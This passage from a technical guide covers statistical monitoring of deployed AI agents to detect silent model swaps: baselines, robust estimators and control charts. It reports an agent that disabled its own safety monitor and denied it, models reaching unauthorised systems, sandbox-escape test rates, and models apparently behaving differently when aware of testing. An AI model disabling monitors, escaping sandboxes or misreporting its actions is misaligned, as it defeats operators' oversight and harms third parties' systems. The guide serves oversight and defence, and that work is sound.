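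The prediction may use only facts that the agent could not have influenced, such as the customer's first message, the value of the order and the time of day. If the agent itself labels the task, a new model may label the same task differently, and the adjustment will then hide part of the swap's effect. The number of steps the agent takes is unsuitable for the same reason. A separate language model that sorts the tasks can also be swapped, so simple rules are safer where they work.

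The task types must also be narrow enough. If refunds after Christmas are larger as well as more numerous, more of them will exceed the limit, and the rate within the refund group will rise even though the model hasn't changed. The operator can correct for this by including the order value in the prediction. Such adjustments don't work for kinds of task that never occurred in the baseline period, and they cannot distinguish a model swap from a change in the harness or the tools. In those cases, the operator needs version numbers in the log or fixed test prompts.

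### How much an unchanged agent varies

An agent's behaviour varies between runs even when neither the agent nor its tasks change. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a published financial research agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven times on the same 18 questions. A separate model judged the answers against 149 criteria. The agent passed between 105 and 123 of them (70% to 83%), and 15 to 28 criteria flipped between pass and fail from one run to the next. The total cost of a run ranged from $28.58 to $34.42, and the cost of a single question ranged from 0.16 to 5.43 times its cost in the previous run.

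An operator who compared two of these runs could easily have concluded that the provider had replaced the model. The researchers could hold only their own settings fixed, so they cannot entirely rule out some change on the provider's side. Live traffic will vary more because its tasks also change.

Galeone and colleagues also tested an actual replacement. The agent's retrieval tool uses its own language model to read company filings, and an automated optimiser changed that model from Sonnet 4.5 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. The bill for the 18 questions fell from $31.79 to $13.90, far outside the normal range, so a chart of cost would have shown the swap at once. A chart of success probably would not have, because the number of criteria passed rose from 105 to 120 and the unchanged agent had produced scores across that whole range. Part of the saving came from Haiku's lower price, though.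 If a provider silently served a cheaper model at the old price, only the change in token counts would affect the bill. The case also shows why it helps to log the model name for any tool that calls a model itself.

To measure ordinary variation, Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of the same agent configuration into two random halves and tested six measures for a difference at the 95% level. At least one measure seemed to differ in 31% of splits, but three or more did so in only 0.8%. They then compared 60 pairs of different models that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Three or more measures differed in 97% of the pairs. These results are good evidence that behaviour can reveal a swap that the success rate misses, and they are the main argument for combining several measures. Any operator can run the same check on logs from a week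 with no known changes. If random halves of that week differ more often than the limits allow, the operator has underestimated the noise, perhaps by treating dependent calls as independent.

### Telemetry that detects failing sessions

Research on agent failures offers some guidance on which log fields to measure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) collected 2,823 sessions from three agent frameworks, using three models run locally and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The aim was to detect, during a session, when the agent had begun to loop, drift from its goal or accumulate tool errors. Detecting a swap is a different problem, since a model can fail in a session without having changed, and a swapped model may complete every session.

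Dubey's basic monitor receives 43 numbers for each step. Thirty-two summarise the text, four describe token surprisal (how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions), and the rest cover the type of action, the latency, the output length and any error. The monitor learns from healthy sessions to predict the next step, then adds up its prediction errors until the total crosses a limit.

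In the four sets of sessions that included token surprisal, removing it changed the monitor's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a failing session above a healthy one) by 0.000. This is convenient for operators, because many providers do not return the probabilities needed to calculate surprisal. Dubey did not test swap detection, so surprisal may still help there. The recommended configuration also leaves out latency, because it depends on the machine.

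Dubey also took a failure monitor fitted to Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, on matched tasks and tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy sessions, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. Refitting it on Llama's own sessions raised the AUROC to 0.89. The two models evidently behaved quite differently even in healthy sessions. An operator who already runs such a monitor could therefore treat a sudden rise in its alarms as a possible sign of a swap, and should expect to refit the monitor after a swap.

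The monitor was much better at detecting unsafe actions than false statements. On an outside benchmark of unsafe sessions, it detected 51% of the sessions in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. An operator who worries mainly about wrong answers will need to check the answers as well as chart the telemetry.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

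All these measures depend on a complete log. Khatchadourian tested the effect of missing entries by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 sessions in which two models had repeated the same arithmetic tasks. The repeats still agreed perfectly, whether the edit removed the first call or every call, because each repeat had lost the same calls. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half the sessions, because the other half required no tools. Comparing the log with a second record, which the tool-running software had written as each call finished, revealed every deletion.

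An agent with access to its own logging code can create such gaps itself. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had removed its monitor while copying code and then denied it. An agent can stop the log just as effectively by accident, for example while tidying up a configuration file.

The harness or the tool servers should write the log, using an account the agent cannot use and storage where it cannot edit or delete entries. The operator can then check the number of calls in the log against the tool servers' own counts, and the number of tokens against the provider's bill. None of the measures should come from the agent's own summary of what it did, because a new model may describe the same actions differently, which would look like a change in behaviour.

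## Setting a baseline, including one that already contains misbehaviour

Any error in the baseline affects every later comparison with it. Random error shrinks as the operator collects more data. Misbehaviour or an earlier model swap in the baseline data is harder to deal with, because more data of the same kind won't remove it.

### How much data a baseline needs

In the online shop, 2% of sessions contain a forbidden call, but the operator has to estimate that rate. For a rate *p* and *n* independent sessions, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For one day of 1,000 sessions, this is 0.44 percentage points, so a baseline taken from a single day could easily be 1.6% or 2.4%.

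A common rule sets the upper limit at the baseline plus three standard errors of the daily rate. If the baseline equals the true rate of 2%, the limit is 3.3%. An alarm then requires at least 34 sessions with a forbidden call in one day, which happens by chance about once in 410 days. The table shows how often false alarms occur if the baseline estimate is one standard error too low or too high. About a third of baseline estimates are off by more than one standard error.

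| Length of baseline | Standard error of the estimated rate | False alarms if the estimate is too low | False alarms if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.44 points | Every 20 days | Every 63 years |
| 1 week | 0.17 points | Every 4 months | Every 4 years |
| 4 weeks | 0.08 points | Every 8 months | Every 2 years |

With the one-day baseline that is too high, false alarms are very rare, but a swap that raises the rate to 3% takes an average of 23 days to detect instead of four.

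Averages over possible baselines can hide this problem. The two outcomes for a one-day baseline average more than 31 years between false alarms, but an operator with the low estimate gets one every three weeks. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length increases. An operator has only one baseline and needs to know how the chart performs with it. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves, for a chart that combines several measures, that the time to a false alarm follows a geometric distribution once the baseline is fixed. Every observation then has the same chance *q* of a false alarm, and the mean wait is 1/*q*. With the low one-day estimate, *q* is about 5%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the first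 30 days is 79%, compared with 7% with the correct limit.

Two studies of more elaborate charts recommend at least 100 groups of baseline measurements. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulated 200 baselines of each size for a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence over time. With 25 groups, the mean time to a false alarm ranged from about 24 to 31, against a target of 30. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends the same minimum for a chart that tracks a moving average of variances.

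Those groups contained only five measurements each, though, whereas a day at the shop contains 1,000 sessions. Four weeks are enough to estimate the shop's average rate well, but less adequate for estimating how much the rate varies from day to day, because that estimate uses only 28 values. A standard deviation calculated from 28 days has a standard error of about 14%, and 100 days would halve that error.

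But a longer baseline is more likely to include a swap or a new harness version. An operator who uses an alias that gets a new snapshot every month or two will rarely have 100 days from one model. AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests two to four weeks, which seems a sensible starting point for an agent as busy as the shop's. An agent with 50 sessions a day would need 20 times as many days to estimate the rate as precisely.

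An operator who can't wait can widen the limits to allow for estimation error. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) does this by simulation. It draws many artificial baselines from the real one, calculates the limit each would need for the desired false-alarm rate, and uses the results to choose a limit that is wide enough with, say, 90% probability. For the shop's four-week baseline, this would raise the limit from 3.3% to about 3.5% and slow detection slightly.

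Another approach is to skip the limits and test each new day directly against the baseline sample. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that if each test is valid and the alarm goes off when the p-value is at most α, the mean time to a false alarm is at least (1 + 1/α)/2. This holds however the tests depend on each other, which is useful because they all share one baseline. To guarantee a mean of 200 days, the operator needs an α of about 0.25%. The guarantee is still an average over possible baselines, so it doesn't protect an operator who happened to draw a bad one.

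### Weekly cycles

Suppose the shop's rate is 1.8% from Monday to Friday and 2.5% at weekends, when people return more clothes. The average over the week is still 2%. A baseline taken from one working week would set the limit at 3.1%, and about one weekend day in seven or eight would then raise a false alarm.

A baseline should cover whole weeks. Even then, with a limit of 3.3%, about one weekend day in 20 would raise an alarm. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends work better, as do residuals from a prediction that includes the day of the week. A separate baseline for each day of the week would be excessive, because four weeks contain only four of each day.

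The number of sessions also changes over the week, so the operator has to recalculate the limit from each day's count. If the shop has only 400 sessions on a Sunday, the standard error of that day's rate is 0.7 points and the limit should be 4.1%. No four-week baseline can cover Christmas or the end of the financial year, so the operator needs last year's data for those periods or should expect some false alarms.

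### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until the operator replaces it, while a rolling baseline covers the most recent data, such as the last four weeks. AWS recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS explains that normal behaviour changes as an agent's use grows, and that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

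The same guidance lists gradual drift as a main reason to monitor behaviour, but a rolling baseline is bad at detecting it. Suppose the shop's rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, perhaps because the provider is slowly moving traffic to a new model. After 20 weeks it has doubled to 4%. The average of the previous four weeks is never more than about 0.2 points below the current rate, which is less than half a standard error. The operator would expect about one alarm in the 20 weeks, and could easily dismiss it as chance. With a fixed baseline, the chart would raise an alarm on a quarter of days by week 10 and on 85% of days by week 20, because the agent really had got worse.

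Rolling baselines also leave less time to detect an abrupt swap. If the rate jumps from 2% to 3%, the chance of an alarm is 25% on the first day. Two weeks later, half of the baseline comes from the new model and the daily chance has fallen to about 4%. The chance of no alarm before the new model fills the whole baseline, after 28 days, is roughly 10%. With a fixed baseline, the chance of no alarm over the same period is well under 0.1%.

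Still, AWS is right that usage changes, and a fixed baseline for a fast-growing agent may soon be useless. The operator can compromise by using a rolling baseline for measures that depend heavily on usage, such as cost, and a fixed one for forbidden calls. Comparing the rolling average with the original baseline every few months would also show a slow doubling. A fixed baseline needs replacing after a confirmed swap, but somebody then has to decide to accept the new behaviour, whereas a rolling baseline incorporates it automatically.

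### How bad days hide themselves

Suppose the shop's baseline covers 70 days, and on seven of them the rate of forbidden calls was 8% instead of 2%. Nobody noticed the increase at the time, which could have been caused by a failing order database or a fault in the provider's serving system.

The damage depends on how the operator calculates the limit. The limits so far have assumed that sessions are independent, but sessions on the same day often share customers and faults, so real daily rates tend to vary more than independence would imply. A careful operator may therefore use the standard deviation of the daily rates instead, but in this case that makes the damage much worse.

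The average rate over the 70 days is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. The 6-point gap between good and bad days contributes a standard deviation of 6 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 1.8 points, and chance variation within days contributes about 0.5, so the total is √(1.8² + 0.5²) = 1.87 points. The upper limit is therefore 2.6% + 3 × 1.87 = 8.2%. If a swap then triples the rate from 2% to 6%, the chart will take more than a year on average to raise an alarm.

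| How the operator sets the limit | Upper limit | Mean delay after a swap to 3% | Mean delay after a swap to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 3.3% | 4 days | 1 day |
| Contaminated: average and spread of daily rates | 8.2% | Practically never | Over a year |
| Contaminated: average only, assuming independent sessions | 4.1% | 7 weeks | 1 day |
| Contaminated: median and typical distance from it | 3.3–3.8% | 4–12 days | 1 day |

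Checking the baseline for unusual days first may not reveal the bad ones, because they also inflate the spread used to judge them. Statisticians call this masking. If a share ε of days is equally bad, a typical bad day lies at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations above the average, however bad it is. For ε = 10%, this maximum is exactly 3. Even if the rate on those days had been 50% instead of 8%, a typical one would still have been just inside a limit of three standard deviations.

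A common routine is to drop every day outside the limits, recalculate and repeat. With 10% bad days at 8%, this may work. Two or three of the seven bad days would probably exceed 8.2% by chance, and removing them would lower the limit enough to expose others. With 20% bad days the limit is 10.6%, so almost certainly none of them would exceed it and the routine would stop without removing anything. That much contamination is plausible. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) uses 20% in its models of the disturbances likely to occur in real baselines. One model scatters the bad values in both directions and another only upwards, which is closer to the case of forbidden calls.

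### Medians, trimming and their limits

The average and the standard deviation give every value full weight. A single corrupted value can therefore ruin either of them (*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, 2019). Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme values.

The simplest replacement for the average is the median. For the spread, the operator can take each day's distance from the median and find the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. In the shop's contaminated baseline, the median is about 2.0% and the MAD is 0.3 or 0.4 points. This puts the limit between 3.3% and 3.8%, and the bad days are far above it.

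The method's drawback is the uncertainty in that limit. On clean data, the MAD needs more days than the standard deviation to reach the same precision. *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes* (2022) combines robust estimators with groups of different sizes, which suits a shop that is quieter on Sundays. Besides the median and the MAD, it uses the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of values, and the Shamos estimator, which is based on the median distance between pairs. Both are more precise than the median and the MAD on clean data, but they tolerate only about 29% contamination, compared with 50%.

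The operator can also trim the baseline, for example by dropping the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of days and averaging the rest. This would remove all seven bad days in the shop's baseline, but if there had been nine, two would have stayed in. The remaining days also vary less than a full set would, so the operator has to correct the estimated spread upwards.

These methods assume that most days are good and that unusual days are bad. If rates are normally much higher on weekends, which make up 29% of days, the median will describe weekdays and the chart will raise alarms every weekend, so the operator should adjust for the weekly cycle first. Medians also fail for rare acts. If an agent does something once every ten days, the median daily count and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are both zero, which leaves no usable limit.

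Ignoring the days that a robust method has set aside is also risky. *A warping function-based control chart for detecting distributional changes in damage-sensitive features* (Chen, Chen and Lei, 2026) describes a chart for bridge sensors that reduces the influence of short disturbances, because damage to a bridge usually persists whereas interference soon passes. With agents, a short disturbance may be what the operator is looking for, since serving faults and rerouting can last a few days or less. The bad days shouldn't affect the limits, but somebody should still investigate them.

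### Several measures at once

Checking each measure against its own median will miss a day whose values are normal separately but unusual together. For example, cost usually rises with the number of model requests, so a day with slightly more requests than usual and a slightly lower bill may point to a cheaper model.

The minimum covariance determinant is a standard robust method for this case. The operator chooses a share of days to trust, usually between half and three quarters. The computer looks for the subset of that size whose values cluster most tightly, meaning that their covariance matrix (a table of how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together) has the smallest determinant. It calculates the averages and covariances from that subset alone, so bad days can't inflate the spread unless they are in the subset. It then measures how far every day in the baseline lies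 from those averages, allowing for the correlations between measures.

Outlying days can still enter the subset the method selects if there are too many of them, or if they resemble each other so closely that they form the tightest cluster. The method also needs many days of data. With ten measures, the covariance matrix contains 55 separate numbers, and estimating them from three quarters of a four-week baseline, only 21 days, would give a very unstable result. *Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner, 2021) develops a robust procedure for baselines with many measures and few observations, and tests it in simulations with and without outliers. An operator can also use hourly data or, more simply, fewer measures.

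### Searching the baseline for an earlier swap

If the baseline contains an earlier swap, the abnormal days are consecutive, so their order can reveal it. Suppose the provider replaced the model after day 50 of the 70, and the rate rose from 2% to 3%. Most of the later days would look normal on their own, but the average for the last 20 days would be about seven standard errors higher than the average for the first 50.

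A change-point search looks for a date when the rate of a behaviour changed. It compares the rates before and after every possible date and keeps the date with the largest difference relative to its standard error. Because the search picks the largest of many differences, an ordinary significance test would too often find a change where there is none. The operator can instead shuffle the days at random 1,000 times and repeat the search each time. If the real order gives a larger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator needs to remove weekly cycles first, because shuffling destroys them.

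The search works poorly for bad days scattered over the ten weeks and for changes in the first or last few days, where one side of the split has little data. It can't find a swap that happened before the baseline began. When it finds a date, the operator can check it against harness versions, returned model names and provider notices. Only the days after the last change show how the current model behaves, so they make the better baseline if the agent's behaviour on those days is acceptable.

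### Reading old sessions

Statistical methods cover only what the log measures. A script can count blocked refunds, but a person has to read the sessions to notice that the agent has been inventing a returns policy. It therefore makes sense for people to read a random sample of baseline sessions before the operator adopts the limits. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%, so rare misbehaviour calls for a targeted search.

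Such misbehaviour can go unnoticed in a log for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026 but was discovered only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

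Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. No random sample of a practical size would have found four cases among 481 million. But the targeted search depended on knowing what to look for, which an operator with a new agent may not know.

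### Misbehaviour that never changes

If the shop's agent had attempted forbidden calls in 8% of sessions on every day of the baseline, the median would be 8%, trimming would leave the rate at 8%, the most tightly clustered days would centre on 8%, and a change-point search would find nothing, because all of these methods look for differences within the data. Human reviewers might notice the problem, but only if they judged the sessions against a written rule rather than the agent's usual behaviour.

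An agent's operator needs absolute limits that don't depend on the agent's past behaviour, as well as a baseline. Manufacturers likewise distinguish control limits, which they calculate from how a machine has been running, from specification limits, which are based on what the customer will accept. A machine can stay within its control limits even if every part it makes is the wrong size.

For some acts the absolute limit is zero. If an agent sends a customer's card details to an outside address, the operator needs an alert after the first case, whatever the baseline rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a control for the company's own agents. When a classifier flags a forbidden attempt, the control blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

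For less serious acts the operator can set a ceiling. Suppose the shop decides that at most 1% of sessions may contain an attempted forbidden call. Allowing three standard errors for chance, a day with 20 or more such sessions exceeds the ceiling. The agent with its steady rate of 2% would do this on about half of all days while its control chart showed nothing unusual. It needs a better prompt or model, and a more sensitive chart wouldn't help. Conversely, the chart can flag a change that stays well under the ceiling, such as a swap that doubles the rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. The operator would still want to know that the model had changed.

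An external reference, such as a set of sessions that people have audited against written rules, helps to set the ceiling on the misbehaviour rate. The operator then knows how many of those sessions were acceptable, but a small audit gives only a rough figure. With 300 audited sessions and a true misbehaviour rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. Removing the bad sessions and using the rest as a baseline is a mistake, because the baseline rate would then be zero, which the agent has never achieved.

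The operator can also run the same tasks in a test environment on a reference model whose behaviour people have already checked, ideally an open-weight one whose weights have not changed. If the deployed agent attempts forbidden calls four times as often as the reference model, its steady rate is not an unavoidable result of the tasks. The reference model may have the same fault, though, especially if both models were trained on similar data.

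### Two swaps in Anthropic's sandbox tests

Results that Anthropic published in November 2026 show how much the choice of baseline matters. Its tests place a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, and deliberately leave a weakness in it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in an evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

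If an agent behaved at these rates over 1,000 sessions a day, a swap from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would cut the daily count from about 390 to 31. A chart that also detects decreases would raise an alarm on the first day, even though the change is a large improvement. Before the swap, however, the agent would have been in control at 39%, with an upper limit of about 44%, and an operator who had never used another model might have thought that rate was normal.

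A swap from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would change the daily count from 33 to 31. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 120,000 sessions from each model, or four months of data on each side of the swap, so the operator would need other measures to tell the two models apart.

The rates also depend on what counts as misbehaviour. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic evaluation, Siren, that gives models routine tasks and places something useful just outside the sandbox. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren distinguishes reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without any plausible authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used outside material without plausible authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 used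 it without plausible authorisation in 25.8%. An operator has to settle on one definition before collecting the baseline, or a later change of definition will look like a model swap.

The harness also strongly affected the results. Faisal reports that putting a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules in the system prompt made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. An operator could therefore reduce a steady rate of misbehaviour without changing the model, and would then need a new baseline.

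None of these figures measure how often the models misbehave in real use. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran the Siren tests without the safeguards in its released products. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic did not report how far this changed the models' behaviour. Part of the improvement since Mythos 5 could therefore be specific to tests.

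Figures from real use are much lower. A September 2026 Anthropic report covering Mythos 5.1 put certain unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It counted different actions in a different unit from the test rates, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If something happened in 0.01% of the shop's sessions, the operator would see one case every ten days and would need about three months of data to notice that the rate had doubled. For harmful acts this rare, an alert on every case is far more useful than a control chart.

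## Charts for a single measure and how long they take to detect a swap

The three standard control charts differ in how they use past data. A Shewhart chart uses only the latest day's data, an EWMA gives older days less and less weight, and a CUSUM adds up evidence for as long as the data point towards a change.

### The Shewhart chart

The online shop's daily chart is a Shewhart chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart, with a baseline of 2% and a limit of 3.3%. Its parameters are the number of sessions in each group and the distance from the baseline to the limit. It raises an alarm when 34 sessions in a day include a forbidden call, which gives a false alarm about once every 410 days.

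The chart is easy to explain and detects large changes quickly, but it uses only the current day's count and ignores earlier days. At the baseline rate, a day with 33 or more such sessions occurs about once in eight months. Seven days in a row with exactly 33 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, yet the chart would raise no alarm.

It is also slower than necessary to detect a large change if the operator checks the count only at midnight. If the rate jumps to 6%, the count reaches 34 after about 570 sessions, and the operator could raise the alarm then, which statisticians call curtailed sampling. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated its effect for groups of 100 observations and a baseline rate of 1%. For a jump to 50%, it cut the mean delay from 56.5 observations to 9.5. They add that it has rarely been used.

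### The EWMA

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries some of the past forward. If *x*ₜ is the rate on day *t*, the chart plots

*E*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁,

starting from the baseline rate. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the chart forgets. With λ = 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. With λ = 1, the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart.

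Averaging reduces random variation, so the limit can be closer to the baseline. Once the chart has run for a while, the standard deviation of the average is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single day. For λ = 0.2 this factor is one third, which reduces it from 0.44 percentage points to 0.15. A limit of about 2.4% then gives false alarms about as rarely as the Shewhart chart's limit of 3.3%. If a swap raises the rate to 3%, the average moves to 2.2% on the first day, 2.36% on the second and 2.49% on the third, so the chart typically raises an alarm around the third day.

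An EWMA chart suits moderate, lasting changes. A smaller λ makes it better at detecting slight changes but slower to react to large ones. The chart works for any daily average, including cost and steps per session, and the operator doesn't have to specify what the new behaviour will look like.

### The CUSUM

Small changes can be hard to see even in plenty of data. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, plotted a random sequence whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 values. The change isn't visible in the plot, but a statistic that accumulated evidence detected it about 500 values after it occurred.

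The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, accumulates evidence in the form of likelihood ratios. The operator chooses a new rate that the chart should detect quickly, say 6%, and asks of each session how much more probable its outcome would be at 6% than at 2%. A forbidden call is three times as probable, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10. A session without one is slightly less probable (94% instead of 98%), and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.042. If *Z*ₜ is the value for session *t*, the chart follows the rule

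*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ), with *S*₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.

Before a swap, the average change per session is 0.02 × 1.10 − 0.98 × 0.042 = −0.019, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a swap that raises the rate to 6%, the average change is 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 = +0.0267, and the sum climbs. Without the reset to zero, months of normal behaviour would build up a large negative total, which the increases after the swap would have to cancel before the chart could raise an alarm.

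If nothing has changed, a chart with threshold *h* runs for an average of at least *e*ʰ sessions before a false alarm. Setting *h* to 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 sessions, or ten days at the shop. After the swap, the sum rises by an average of 0.0267 per session and takes about 340 sessions to reach the threshold, so the chart should detect the swap in about eight hours.

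Hospitals use the same chart to monitor failures after treatment, and patients differ in risk much as sessions differ in task. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted version, in which each patient has their own expected failure rate and the chart is designed to detect a change in the odds of failure. At the shop, 8% of refund sessions normally contain a forbidden call, compared with 0.5% of other sessions. If the chart is set to detect the same increase in odds as before, a refund session without a forbidden call lowers the chart by 0.157, and any other session without one lowers it by 0.011. A post-Christmas surge in refunds therefore brings more forbidden calls but also larger subtractions, so the chart stays low.

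### Setting the threshold accurately

The guarantee of *e*ʰ is safe but very loose. With a threshold of 9.21, the shop's chart would average more than 750,000 sessions between false alarms, or about two years instead of the guaranteed ten days. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* (Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues) gives exact figures for a chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. Its threshold is equivalent to *h* = 4.89, which guarantees an average of only 133 observations between false alarms, while the true average is 29,249.

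This happens because the guarantee is calculated as if every session started a fresh attempt to reach *h*. The evidence added up from any given session onwards has a probability of at most *e*⁻ʰ of ever reaching *h* by chance. But most sessions change the sum by only 0.042, so sums that start at neighbouring sessions are almost identical, and there are far fewer separate attempts than sessions.

An operator who relies on the guarantee therefore gets fewer false alarms than intended and pays for them with delay. The alternative is to calculate the mean run length with a Markov chain, a model in which the next value depends only on the current one. The calculation for the shop has four steps:

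1. Rescale the chart so that a session without a forbidden call subtracts 1 and a session with one adds 26. (The exact figure is 26.4, and rounding it amounts to choosing a new rate of 6.1% instead of 6%.)
2. List every whole number from zero up to the threshold. From each value, the chart can move to only two others, with probabilities of 98% and 2%.
3. Put the probabilities of moving between values below the threshold into a matrix **R**.
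4. Solve (**I** − **R**)⁻¹**1**, where **I** is the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones. The result is the mean run length from each starting value.

Repeating this for several thresholds shows that *h* ≈ 4.9 is enough for a mean of 10,000 sessions. The mean delay after a swap to 6% is then about 160 sessions, compared with about 320 for the threshold of 9.21. (The formula's 340 was slightly too high.)

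For a measure that isn't limited to whole numbers, such as cost, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* uses the standard approximation, which divides the range below the threshold into equal intervals and represents each by its midpoint. Setting the threshold by simulation is even simpler. The operator draws sessions at random from the baseline, runs the chart until it raises an alarm, repeats this 1,000 times and adjusts the threshold until the average run length matches the target. Run lengths vary so much that 1,000 runs determine the mean only to within about 3%.

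A chart can also start at half its threshold instead of zero. This head start helps after a repair that may not have worked. In the example of Saccucci and colleagues, it cuts the mean delay from 527 observations to 335, while the mean time to a false alarm falls by only 5%. They report that the chemical company DuPont used head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day. The advantage disappears once the chart has returned to zero.

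### What determines the delay

The average gain per session after the swap, 0.0267, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. For a yes-or-no observation, it is

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)),

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. It measures how much evidence an average observation provides that the behaviour has changed. If γ is the required mean number of sessions between false alarms, the delay is roughly

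ln γ / *D*.

The logarithm appears because chance rarely produces a long run of misleading evidence. Each unit added to the alarm threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, whereas the sum rises at a steady rate after a real swap. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore requires raising the threshold by only 2.3 units, which delays detection of a swap to 6% by 86 sessions.

The divergence has a much larger effect on the delay. For a rise from 2% to 3%, *D* is only 0.0022, a twelfth of its value for a rise to 6%, so the delay is about twelve times as long. For small changes, *D* is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. A swap that affects only some requests is much harder to detect for the same reason.

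The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM in 1954 as a practical tool, without proving it optimal. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the first such proof came from Gary Lorden in 1971. Lorden judged a chart by its worst average delay across all possible times of the change and all possible data before it. He proved that, among charts with the same minimum mean time to a false alarm, the CUSUM's worst average delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion.

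These theorems assume that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are both known. They also concern the worst case, which for a CUSUM is a swap that happens when the sum is at zero. The sum is often a little higher when a real swap happens. In the example of Saccucci and colleagues, averaging over the values the sum usually takes reduces the delay from 527 observations to 488.

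### Delays for small and large changes

The table compares four charts, each set to give a false alarm about once in 410 days. The delays are approximate means that assume the swap happens at midnight, sessions are independent, and the baseline is known exactly. The two CUSUMs update after every session and start from zero.

| Chart | Swap to 2.5% | Swap to 3% | Swap to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, daily, limit 3.3% | 21 days | 4 days | 1 day |
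| EWMA, daily, λ = 0.2, limit 2.4% | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| CUSUM designed for 3%, *h* = 6.55 | 9 days | 2.6 days | 0.4 days |
| CUSUM designed for 6%, *h* = 8.57 | 39 days | 7 days | 0.3 days |

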